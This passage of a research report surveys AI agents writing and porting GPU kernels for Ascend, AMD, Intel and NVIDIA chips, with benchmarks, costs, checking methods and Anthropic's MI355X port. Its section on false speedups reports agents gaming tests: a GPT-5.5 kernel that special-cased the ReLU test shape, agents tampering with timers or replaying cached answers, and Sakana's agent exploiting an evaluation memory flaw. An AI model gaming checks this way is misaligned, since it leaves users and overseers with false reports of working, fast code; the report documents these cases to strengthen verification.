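| Costa and colleagues | PTX | NVIDIA L40S, H100, B200 | 22 kernels | GPT-6 Astra | All, on numerical tests | 0.83 to 3.34 times Triton |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, models and baselines differ. PyTorch is easier to beat when it runs several kernels in a row that one kernel could replace than when it calls a single well-tuned kernel.

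**A simplified language** suits a chip whose own language requires a lot of detail that rarely affects the kernel's design. Wen and colleagues' language looks like Triton but has explicit steps for copying in, computing and copying out. The model first writes the kernel in this language, guided by examples that human experts wrote for similar operations. It then translates the kernel into AscendC in up to four passes, covering the planning code, the set-up, the computation and, where necessary, the padding. The harness compiles the code after each pass and sends any errors back to the model.

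This raised correctness to 90%, but speed varied widely. All five optimiser kernels, which update a model's weights during training, matched or beat PyTorch. The five reduction kernels, which perform operations such as summing a row, were all correct, but none reached 80% of PyTorch's speed because the simplified language could not express the low-level instructions they needed. The tests also left out matrix multiplication and convolution, since Ascend's matrix unit has a different programming interface. This is a serious omission because language models spend so much of their running time on matrix multiplication.

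A test on two new operations from DeepSeek better reflects practical use. The generated kernels were correct from the start and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch. Within a day, an experienced AscendC developer working with an AI model raised those figures to as much as 15.9 and 7.2 times. The automatic versions were useful first drafts, but they ran at less than half the speed of the final ones.

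**An existing portable language** is the easiest choice when the chip already has a good compiler for it. On Intel's Arc B580, a desktop graphics card, the system built by Sereda and colleagues cut the time for one matrix multiplication and the three steps after it from 23.5 to 5.73 milliseconds. PyTorch was writing large intermediate results to main memory and reading them back, whereas the new kernel did the later steps before the data left the chip. The new kernel also used 16-bit numbers for the multiplication, so part of the gain came from lower precision.

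The same system gained much less on NVIDIA's B200 than on Intel's hardware. It rewrote three kernels in NVIDIA's own software for serving language models, with a largest gain of 43%, but the throughput of the whole model rose by only 2.12%. That is still worth about $21 million a year to a buyer that spends $1 billion a year on such chips. Agents therefore weaken NVIDIA's lock-in only if they improve a rival's kernels by more than they improve NVIDIA's, which seems likely where the rival's kernels are poor to begin with.

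**Assembly**, the readable form of a chip's machine instructions, may be the only option for a new chip without a mature compiler. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write it for three accelerators. Two were simulated: PLENA, a research design, and Coral, Google's open design for small devices. The third was the AMD NPU, a different product from AMD's data-centre GPUs. The agents had each chip's instruction manual, a description of its memory, and tools to search the manual and run their code.

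OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a correct softmax for all five sizes on PLENA, four on Coral and none on the AMD chip. On PLENA it succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts at simple operations, 19 of 40 at combined ones such as attention, and none of 10 at a complete block of a language model. Agents sometimes beat the compiler by a wide margin. The largest speedup was on a sequence of image-processing steps on Coral, where Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a kernel nearly eight times as fast as the compiler's. The compiler had left slow number conversions inside the main loop.

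Expert-written kernels were still much faster. For one type of convolution on Coral, the expert's kernel took 33,327 clock cycles on the smallest input and the agent's took 269,239. On the largest input tested, the agent's kernel took 63 times as many cycles as the expert's and was also slower than the compiler's. Beating an immature compiler is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is good.

**Replacing part of the compiler** with an AI model is worth trying when a kernel runs so often that small gains justify a long search. A compiler normally turns Triton code into low-level instructions through a series of fixed steps. In *AI as a Compiler* (2026), Costa, Castes and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write those instructions, in NVIDIA's PTX, directly from the Triton source. A harness tested and profiled each version, and several agents worked on improvements in parallel.

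The model's versions of simple operations ran about as fast as Triton's. It made larger gains when it reorganised the work. In FlashAttention, a kernel with a softmax in the middle, Triton split each row of scores between two threads, which then had to exchange results. The model gave each thread a whole row, among other changes, and its kernel ran 1.37 times as fast as Triton's. The largest gain, 3.34 times Triton's speed, was on a kernel that unpacks weights stored as single bits. The worst result, 0.83 times Triton's speed, was on a plain 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, the kind of kernel people have tuned most.

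Costa and colleagues suggest that this method could suit new chips, where it might be cheaper than building an optimising compiler. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they all used NVIDIA chips. They also tested whether the model was just reproducing familiar kernels. It correctly translated randomly generated programs of about 150 lines, and when a kernel was named after one operation but contained the code for another, it followed the code. But the model may still be far better at writing PTX than it would be at writing instructions for a new chip.

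A kernel's speed depends heavily on the model that writes it. On one 16-bit matrix multiplication, with the same budget, GPT-5.4's kernel reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's reached 0.97 and GPT-6 Astra's reached 1.00. AscendCraft and KernelCraft date from early 2026, so their results probably understate what a current model could do with the same tools.

### Newer models on Ascend

*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Huawei's chips differently, by giving each agent a working kernel to make faster. Most of the 17 kernels came from Huawei's public libraries, and they were relatively simple and limited mainly by memory access. The agents could submit up to 80 versions of each.

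Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness sped up all 17 kernels, seven of them by more than a factor of two. About 70% of the combinations of model and harness achieved an average speed-up below 1.2x. The harness also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Terra produced correct code for every kernel in all three harnesses, but its average speed-up was 1.69x in OpenAI's Codex and only 1.05x in Claude Code. At least when they start from working code, the best models no longer struggle to write correct AscendC, but making it fast is harder.

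The gains for a whole model are smaller than these figures. One of the kernels takes 8.77% of the computing time when a small Qwen language model processes a short prompt. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Doubling the speed of that kernel would therefore raise throughput by only about 4.6%. An agent has to improve many kernels, or the few that take up most of the running time, to change a buyer's decision.

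### What a kernel costs

The model calls are cheap compared with an engineer's salary. Costa and colleagues generally spent less than $1.50 on each simple kernel and about $5 to $12 on a convolution or matrix multiplication. Zang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on over 15 billion tokens for their whole study, or roughly $1.30 per million. Claude Opus 4.6 needed 1.45 million tokens per correct kernel in Claude Code, while agents built for kernel work averaged 4.99 million, partly because they kept trying to make the kernel faster after it was correct.

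Writing kernels for unfamiliar chips takes more tokens and time. With the same model and harness, the work took 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the five other platforms as on NVIDIA, and 1.67 to 2 times as long. The slowest platform took 18 hours for 110 operations, compared with 9 hours on NVIDIA. On Ascend, Claude Opus 5 typically used 6.6 million tokens to make an existing kernel 10% faster.

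PyTorch has more than 900 basic operations. At $15 per kernel, a complete set would cost about $14,000 in model calls. A real port would cost more because Costa and colleagues tuned each kernel for fixed matrix sizes and one type of chip, while a library has to cover many sizes and chip types. Ten versions of every kernel would cost about $140,000, still a small part of what a large buyer would pay to switch. Engineers' time for testing and integrating the kernels will probably cost more than the model calls.

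Chip time can be a tighter constraint. Every version has to run on the target chip, preferably with nothing else running, to get reliable timings. *AscendGYM* reports that one of the slower agents took about 11 hours per kernel. That could be a problem for a startup with a handful of prototypes, though not for a company with thousands of accelerators. Work can begin on a simulator before the chip exists, but simulators can be slow.

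### Readable documentation and open compilers

Chip makers can improve a model's odds of writing a correct kernel by providing better manuals. Nie and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 three versions of PLENA's instruction manual and asked it to write a linear layer, which is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. With only the syntax of each instruction, the model failed in all five attempts. With examples and timings added, it succeeded once, and with a full description of how each instruction behaves, it succeeded four times. For other chips, the description of memory layout was especially important. On AMD's NPU, removing it cut the successes on two tasks from four in ten to one in ten.

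A single worked example can help as much as a longer manual. After seeing a kernel for a simpler type of attention, GPT-5.2 succeeded at a more complex type in four of five attempts, up from one. Agents also need to be able to search the documentation. Without the tool for searching PLENA's, their successes on four tasks fell from 11 in 20 to 4 in 20.

NVIDIA publishes a manual for PTX but not for SASS, the machine code its chips execute. Nie and colleagues compiled short notes on SASS with an unofficial tool, then gave GPT-5.2 the same ten simple operations as on PLENA, a research chip that hardly anyone has programmed. It succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts in SASS, compared with 37 of 50 on PLENA. Part of the gap may be because SASS is harder to write, but a good manual seems to make up for a lot of missing training data.

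Published source code also helps. Sereda and colleagues skipped some of the most important kernels on the B200, including those for attention, because NVIDIA distributes them only in compiled form, so the agent had no code to start from. Huawei publishes many of its kernels, and Chen and colleagues used them in their searchable collection.

An open compiler should also help. When a closed compiler crashes without a useful message, an agent can only guess at changes to its kernel. With the compiler's source, it could look for the cause and perhaps fix the compiler itself. None of these experiments tested this directly, but the hangs and crashes on Iluvatar CoreX are the kind of problem that access to the source would address.

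Some chip software is now designed for AI agents as well as people to use, such as TT-Lang, a Python-based language for chips from Tenstorrent, a rival of NVIDIA. TT-Lang lets the programmer deal with synchronisation and other details gradually. *Annotation-Driven Migration of CUDA Programs to Tenstorrent Blackhole* (2026) contrasts this language with the conventional compiler that the paper presents, which uses notes added to the code by the programmer to move CUDA programs to the same chips.

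## How to check that a ported kernel is correct and fast

A wrong kernel rarely crashes. It usually returns plausible numbers, and it can look very fast if it skips some of the work. Reading the code doesn't help much when agents write so much of it. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system whose kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. The team tested the kernels instead of proving them correct because the proof tools it examined do not cover the newest tensor-core instructions on NVIDIA's B200.

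The checks below go from cheap to expensive, so a kernel that fails an early one never reaches the later ones.

### Does it compile?

Compiling a kernel catches syntax errors, missing files and instructions that the chip lacks. Current models rarely write kernels that fail to compile. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that every Triton kernel from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 compiled, while 68% of those from an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did not.

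A kernel also has to compile where the customer will use it. One of Qu and colleagues' fastest kernels included every variant the agent might use, spread over 41 to 71 source files. The official test site rejected it three times because it took more than five minutes to build.

### Does it match the reference on unseen inputs?

*KernelBench* (2025) made comparison with a reference implementation the standard way to test AI-written kernels. Its 250 tasks are short PyTorch programs, ranging from single operations to complete neural networks. Its main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. For example, a fast₁ of 40% means that a model's kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch on 40% of the tasks.

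*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test inputs were too predictable because they were all positive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited this on a task called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves positive inputs unchanged. The model's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it untouched. It passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

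Zhang and colleagues now run hidden tests that keep the input shape but multiply the values by 3, 0.01 or −1. Testing new shapes alone would not have exposed the ReLU trick, because the kernel did the computation properly on every other shape.

Testing with new input shapes catches different faults. The softmax kernel in the previous section would skip the last four of 100 rows but pass a test with 128. A kernel from Qu and colleagues rounded numbers to 16 bits inside its matrix multiplications. It passed the official tests but failed on some extra shapes, because the rounding error grew with the length of the sums. Fixing it cut the speedup from 5.73 times to 4.17, although further search reached 15.20. In one period of that project, about 4% of the record-setting kernels that got the extra tests failed them after passing the ordinary ones.

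Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for one known size is a legitimate way to make it faster. That is fine for a model that always runs at one size, but a company that serves a language model receives prompts of different lengths, so it should vary both the shapes and the values when testing.

### Is the numerical error tolerable?

Two correct kernels can give slightly different answers. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order changes the last digits, and tiling changes the order. PyTorch's usual comparison accepts an output ŷ if every entry is close enough to the reference y:

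|ŷ − y| ≤ a + r·|y|

KernelBench sets both a and r to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. The fixed allowance a is too loose when the correct answers are very small. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each output row adds up to 1, so the average entry is about 0.0000025. That is about 4,000 times smaller than the allowance, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

Agarwal and colleagues found that an output of all zeros would pass the correctness check on 4 of the 60 tasks they examined. Two faulty kernels in their own experiments had benefited from this weakness. One split each softmax row into chunks and normalized each chunk separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The team considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and recorded a 283-fold speedup.

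They recommend measuring the error against the size of the whole output:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

Here ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of y's squared entries. An output of all zeros gives exactly 1, so it fails. They also check known properties of an operation, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

There is no single right tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to reflect the needs of production systems. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) took a better approach for 16-bit and 32-bit tasks. It ran each reference repeatedly on random inputs to measure normal error, then added a 25% margin.

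Even if each kernel's output is within a sensible tolerance, the complete model may not work. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a kernel in AMD's AITER library that used uninitialised memory. With that kernel, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. AMD fixed the bug in June 2026. A month later, the score still fell to about 80% when the system handled 64 requests at a time, compared with about 94% at every other load, so a test at only 32 or 128 requests would have missed the problem.

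### Is it faster than the best alternative?

A speedup depends as much on the old kernel as on the new one. Recent NVIDIA chips can run 32-bit matrix multiplications on their tensor cores with a small loss of precision, and developers can turn this on with one line of code. KernelBench's usual PyTorch baseline leaves it off. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on and added their hidden tests, the average for GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. On KernelBench's middle level, where most tasks combine a convolution or a matrix multiplication with a few other steps, the fairer baseline caused nearly all of the fall.

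Very short tasks also give misleading timings, because launching a kernel can take longer than running it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to its benchmark, therefore enlarged many tasks. The ReLU task's running time rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

A fair speed test compares the ported kernel with the fastest kernel the buyer could otherwise use on the same chip at the same precision. If that alternative is slow, as it often is on a new chip, the chip's hardware limits are a more reliable standard.

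### The roofline limit

A kernel cannot do arithmetic faster than the chip's peak, or faster than main memory can supply the data. The roofline limit combines the two:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a chip that can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and move 4 trillion bytes a second, a kernel that does 50 operations per byte can reach at most 4 × 50 = 200 trillion operations a second. If it reaches 150 trillion, it is at 75% of its limit, which is good, although its utilisation is only 15%. Arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, limits a kernel only above 250 operations per byte. ReLU on 16-bit numbers reads two bytes and writes two bytes for each operation, so even a perfect ReLU kernel would have a utilisation of 0.1% on this chip.

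The same calculation shows when a claimed speed is impossible. The Stanford lab applies it to the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix multiplication from the first section, running on an NVIDIA H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the three matrices takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the minimum is 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel's reported time is shorter, the kernel skipped some work or used lower precision, or someone measured the time wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues investigated their 283-fold speedup only because it was physically impossible.

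Good kernels usually fall short of the limit, because it assumes that the chip never waits and reads each input only once. PyTorch falls much further short. *SOLAR* (2026), which presents a tool for calculating the limit, reports that ordinary PyTorch took 4.3 times the minimum time on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times on its complete networks. The second figure probably exaggerates the room for improvement, since it assumes that intermediate results never go through main memory. Even so, a kernel can easily beat PyTorch while wasting most of the chip's capacity. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its closeness to the limit.

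### Current scores

Their benchmark, which NVIDIA publishes, therefore includes the limit in the score. It has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, all for the B200. If T is the kernel's time, T₀ the time of an optimised PyTorch version and L the limit, then

score = (T₀ − L) / ((T − L) + (T₀ − L))

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the optimised baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. For example, if the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

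These are recent results on KernelBench and its successors:

| Source | Tasks | Model | Compared with | Correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 247 from KernelBench | GPT-5.5 | PyTorch using tensor cores | 98.4% | 0.88 times on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 56 single operations from KernelBench | GPT-5.6 | The fastest of several PyTorch versions | 91.1% | Faster on 39.3% |
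| Qu and colleagues | 209 from SOL-ExecBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | NVIDIA's optimised PyTorch version | 100% | 4.40 times on average |

Qu and colleagues' kernels led three of the benchmark's four categories on 11 November 2026, with scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. Much of their advantage probably comes from the method. Zhang and colleagues took the best of five separate attempts with no feedback, whereas Qu's team at Amazon ran over a thousand agent sessions at once and let them build on earlier kernels. These results make it hard to argue that models cannot beat well-tuned PyTorch. But the gains were uneven. Two kernels were slower than NVIDIA's version, and plain matrix multiplications were among the kernels furthest from the limit.

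All three teams used NVIDIA chips, so these scores are only indirect evidence about ports. Ascend has its own test, CANN Bench.

### Does the whole system speed up?

The formula in the previous section for the effect of one kernel on a whole model is known as Amdahl's law. A kernel that takes 30% of the running time and becomes twice as fast speeds up the whole by

1 / (0.7 + 0.3/2) ≈ 1.18 times

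Even if the kernel took no time at all, the gain would be only 1 / 0.7, or 1.43 times.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of a model's running time on NVIDIA's A100 better kernels could affect. Language models spent most of their time in matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already tuned. Kernels with obvious room for improvement took 8.9% to 16.8% of the time. Making those kernels infinitely fast would speed up the model by 10% to 20%, but the team's realistic estimate was 1.3% to 2.5%. In a recommendation model, such kernels took as much as 58.2% of the time, and the realistic gain was 8.6%.

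These estimates assume excellent multiplication kernels, which a new chip may not have. AMD's *GEAK V3*, on its kernel-writing agent, reports that one better attention kernel raised DeepSeek V4's throughput to 2.1 times its previous level on an AMD chip. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken at least 52% of the running time. The gain helps anyone who owns the chip, but it also suggests the old kernel was poor.

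A faster kernel can slow down the system if it uses more memory, because the server then has room for fewer users. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at peak than PyTorch.

### How reported speedups turn out to be false

Some false speedups are honest mistakes, such as a weak baseline. Others occur because agents rewarded for fast times sometimes find ways to get them without doing the work. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for this. Some hid work from the timer or replaced the timing function. Others saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. The team now gives each run fresh inputs, clears the chip's cache, and checks the timer for tampering.

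Calls to a ready-made library are harder to judge, because they don't show whether the model can write kernels, but a customer may be happy with one. Qu and colleagues rejected a solution that passed every automatic check because it fell back on a library, and kept a kernel that ran at 0.30 times the baseline's speed. That was right for a test of kernel writing, but in a real port the library call would have been the better choice.

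The best-known false speedups came from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. In February 2025 it announced an agent that turned PyTorch code into CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times, with a median of 1.34 times across 250 KernelBench tasks. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the team had already caught the agent reusing the results of an earlier PyTorch run and had thrown those scores out.

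The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of Sakana's AI-written kernels and found that the agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana admitted this within days, apologised and promised a revised paper.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which appeared that September, found that a new version of the agent averaged 3.13 times PyTorch's speed on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when tasks with known loopholes were excluded. An outsider could have been suspicious of the first announcement, because the median was modest and the spectacular figures came from a few operations. If Sakana had not also published the kernels, the flaw might have lasted much longer.

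AMD has had to add similar defences to its own agents. Shan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GEAK had at one point been scoring the original kernel instead of the agent's new one. AMD fixed this and added an option that discards any changes the agent makes to the test files. Apex, a related tool, looks for code that just prints "PASS", and bans certain libraries so that an agent cannot pass off AMD's own tuned kernels as its work. Hyperloom, which manages the agents, runs the whole serving system with and without each new kernel before counting the improvement.

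Checking uses a lot of chip time. At one stage, the tests on extra shapes and extreme values took about a quarter of the chip time that Qu and colleagues' agents reserved. The team concluded that the rate of reliable measurements limited progress more than the number of agents did, which supports Bing Xu's argument that checking becomes the bottleneck.

### Questions for any announcement of a port

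- **What exactly did the model port?** It could be one kernel, one stage of inference or a complete system.
- **What did it start from?** Existing kernels for the chip, ready-made libraries and help from engineers all make the job easier.
- **Who controlled the tests?** The model should not have been able to see the test inputs or change the test files.
- **Does the complete model still give equally good answers?** The test should cover the prompt lengths and loads that customers will use.
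- **What was the baseline?** It should be the fastest existing kernel on the same chip, at the same precision.
- **How close is each important kernel to its roofline limit?**
- **How much did the throughput of the whole system rise, and how does its cost per token compare with NVIDIA's?**
- **Can outsiders run the code themselves?**

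## What happened when AI models ported software to AMD chips

Anthropic's port of Claude to AMD's MI355X is the best-known case of an AI model moving software to a chip made by an NVIDIA rival. It is hard to judge because Anthropic has only outlined the work. Better evidence on AMD's software comes from public tests of other models, from AMD's own coding agents and from Meta's experience with training.

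### Anthropic's port to the MI355X

Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, described the port on 23 July 2026 at *Advancing AI 2026*, AMD's launch event for new chips. AMD had supplied a rack of MI355Xs for Anthropic to evaluate, and Brown expected the port to take a lot of work. Instead, one engineer connected the rack to Claude, asked it to get the machine running and left it alone for the weekend. Brown said the performance of "our leading model" kept rising over the weekend. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, recalled asking whether AMD should help and being told that Anthropic was handling it. Shan and colleagues write that Brown did the port himself, but Brown's own account is probably correct.

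Anthropic gave investors a more precise account in November, before its initial public offering. According to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one internal model running at a usable speed on the MI355X. Mythos wrote or ported nearly 100% of the kernels, with little human help. Anthropic said that adopting a new chip platform usually takes dozens of engineers 6 to 12 months.

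International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) quotes Brown telling investors that the model "got Claude running on AMD in just three days". That claim is broader than Anthropic's own footnote, which covers only prompt processing, the first of two stages needed to produce an answer. In this stage the chip works on the whole prompt at once, so the work is mostly large matrix multiplications and is limited mainly by arithmetic speed. In the second stage, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed matters more and the best kernels are different.

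Prompt processing can still be useful on its own, because operators often run the two stages on separate machines. AMD and the chip company Cerebras plan to split the stages between their chips.

The comparison with 12 months is also not quite fair, because 12 months is the time for adopting a whole platform, while the shorter figure covers only one stage of one model. The real saving is therefore probably well below the factor of 60 to 120 that the two figures imply, though it could still be very large.

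Several important details are missing from the public accounts:

- how much throughput Anthropic got from each chip, and how that compares with an NVIDIA chip
- how many kernels the port needed, and how many of them Claude adapted from existing AMD code
- how Anthropic checked the model's answers
- how many tokens and hours of chip time Claude used

AMD publishes the source code of most of its kernels, which may have given the models a starting point. Anthropic had already moved Claude to Amazon's Trainium chips, so its software may have been easier to port than software from a company that had only used CUDA. "Usable" performance means that the one-off cost of switching was low for this part of the job, but it is a poor guide to the running costs.

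The July and November accounts probably describe the same port. Both involve the MI355X and a model working almost alone, and their timescales match, since a long weekend lasts about three days. But in July Brown spoke of Anthropic's leading model and did not limit the work to prompt processing, while the November figures are for one unnamed model. Anthropic has not said whether the two accounts describe the same port, so counting them as one success is safer than counting them as two.

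### The money behind it

AMD and Anthropic both gain if the port sounds easy. The day before Brown's talk, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450-series chips, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the two companies agreed to use Claude to speed up ROCm development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026) reports that AMD planned to buy about half of that stake alongside the share sale.

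Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) warns about this kind of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Still, the order is too large to be a favour. One design for AMD's new Helios racks uses 246 kilowatts per rack, so 2 gigawatts would power about 8,000 racks, or nearly 600,000 chips. Anthropic would be unlikely to commit to that many chips if it expected the software to fail.

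Other big orders are weaker evidence about AMD's software because AMD has offered the buyers so many of its shares. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Shan and colleagues calculate that both could receive AMD shares worth about 105% of what they pay if they buy enough chips and the share price reaches $600. A discount that large could make switching worthwhile even if the software is mediocre.

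### The MI355X against NVIDIA's chips

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that measures how well AMD and NVIDIA chips serve open-weight language models (models that anyone can download). It mostly uses the public software that ordinary customers would install. A server that handles more users at once produces more output in total, but each user receives it more slowly. InferenceX therefore measures total throughput at many speeds per user, and a chip can be ahead at one speed and behind at another.

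AMD improved quickly on the benchmark's original tests, in which a typical request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that software fixes had, in under 30 days, made Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times as fast for each user on AMD chips. The gain was that large mostly because the software was so bad to begin with. The fixes went into the public version of vLLM, so all AMD customers could use them.

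AMD and NVIDIA were much closer on MiniMax M3, another Chinese model. By its own account, AMD took the lead with its MI355X within days of the model's release, and NVIDIA then caught up fast. In July, Shan and colleagues judged that the MI355X had caught up with NVIDIA's B200 on this model.

A month later, AMD's results on the same model were among its worst. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a harder test based on 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Coding agents work in many short steps, and each request repeats nearly everything that came before.

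These were the main results when SemiAnalysis published the test on 24 August 2026. SGLang is an open-source serving program like vLLM, and ATOM is AMD's own serving program.

| Model | Software on the MI355X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang | Level with the B200 on vLLM per dollar until 21 August, then behind |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM | Ahead of NVIDIA's GB300 rack on vLLM per dollar, when requests took 40 to 60 seconds |
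| GLM 5.3 | SGLang | NVIDIA up to 5 times as cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM | Ahead of the GB300 rack per dollar over part of the range |
| Qwen3.5 | SGLang | NVIDIA more than 20 times as fast at 90 tokens a second per user |
| MiniMax M3 | Several | NVIDIA far ahead |

The largest gaps come from particular points on the curves, so they exaggerate the average difference. They still matter to anyone who needs answers at those speeds. On GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens a second, Quilici and colleagues found that NVIDIA would be cheaper per token even if AMD gave its chips away, because the owner would still pay for electricity and hosting.

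Serving software affects the result as much as the chip does. With the ATOM serving software, AMD went from far behind on GLM 5.3 to ahead of NVIDIA's most expensive system over part of the range. But hardly any AI labs want to run ATOM in production, because it lacks many features they need. Most buyers will get slower performance until AMD moves ATOM's improvements into vLLM and SGLang.

Part of the problem on MiniMax M3 was a function missing from ROCm, and even perfect kernels would not have fixed it. A server saves its intermediate results for text it has already read, known as the KV cache, so that it need not process the text again. When the accelerator's memory fills up, the server can move some of the cache to the CPU's memory. Until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many pieces at once, so vLLM had to copy them one after another on AMD chips. As a result, none of AMD's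 best configurations for this model moved any of the cache, whereas NVIDIA's did so whenever they served more than 20 sessions at once.

AMD's leadership had also encouraged its engineers to tune for short, single requests. That explains how the chip could do well on MiniMax M3 in July and badly in August.

The DeepSeek result shows that a lead can be brief. Before 21 August, the MI355X on SGLang matched the B200 on vLLM in performance per dollar, although the B200 on SGLang was already better than both. Then NVIDIA and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, improved vLLM, and the B200 pulled ahead on vLLM too.

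On Kimi K3, however, AMD's MI355X was ahead of the B200 for a while because it has more memory. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. Eight MI355Xs have 2,304 gigabytes between them, but the eight B200s in a server have 1,440, which would leave only 40 to spare. The model therefore had to run across several B200 servers. Until shortly before the test, vLLM could not combine the method for doing so with another technique that speeds up answers, and the MI355X was well ahead until that was fixed.

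### Against a whole rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is harder for AMD's MI355X to compete with than the B200 server is. The NVL72 is a rack that connects 72 chips closely enough to work together on one model, whereas an MI355X server connects eight. In *AMD 2.0* (2025), SemiAnalysis judged that the MI355X was not competitive with this rack.

The rack still had the advantage on DeepSeek V4 Pro in August 2026. It and its successor, the GB300, were NVIDIA's strongest systems for that model, and even NVIDIA's ordinary servers outperformed the MI355X. But the rack costs more, so it is not always the better purchase. On MiniMax M3, NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers gave more throughput per dollar than the rack, partly because nobody had tuned the kernels for spreading that model across so many chips.

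These results can't establish how well Anthropic's port works, because Anthropic runs its own serving software, which may suit AMD's chips better or worse than vLLM does. The results are more useful to buyers that depend on public software, as most do.

### Agents that tune AMD's software

At its July event, AMD announced ROCm.ai, a collection of tools and instructions that help coding agents tune software for AMD chips. Most of its parts were already public. Hyperloom, one of its main programs, runs a complete serving system, finds the kernels that take the most time, and gives them to agents such as GEAK, which writes new versions in Triton, HIP or an AMD language called FlyDSL. In the interview *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* (Bronsdon, 2026), AMD's Anush Elangovan described agents that keep searching for improvements in this way.

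In one case on the MI355X, GEAK rewrote a matrix multiplication that the model runs while generating its answer, and the whole system became 21.8% faster. By Amdahl's law, the old kernel must have taken at least 18% of the running time. The result is more useful than most reported speedups because AMD measured it end to end, with safeguards against false results.

GEAK did less well on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. It got the experts' matrix multiplications to only about 1.1 times their original speed. This matters because many of the largest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, are mixture-of-experts models.

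Hyperloom takes a competitor's result from InferenceX as the target for its agents to beat. Shan and colleagues welcome this because any real improvement helps users. The danger is that agents will tune only for the test, as AMD's engineers did with short prompts. AgentX reduces that danger because its requests look more like real traffic, but it covers only one kind of work.

SemiAnalysis itself used agents to get new models running on release day. For each combination of model, software and chip, an agent downloaded the recommended settings, then ran and monitored the test. If the serving software crashed, the agent looked for the cause and either fixed it or asked a person. The agents and the team contributed several fixes to public software, including one that let MiniMax M3 use a faster method of generating answers on AMD chips. Shan and colleagues say that a team of two and a half engineers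 could not have worked at this pace three to six months earlier.

AMD's engineers fixed a lot by hand over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much of AMD's progress came from agents. Shan and colleagues give the engineers most of the credit for the hardest work.

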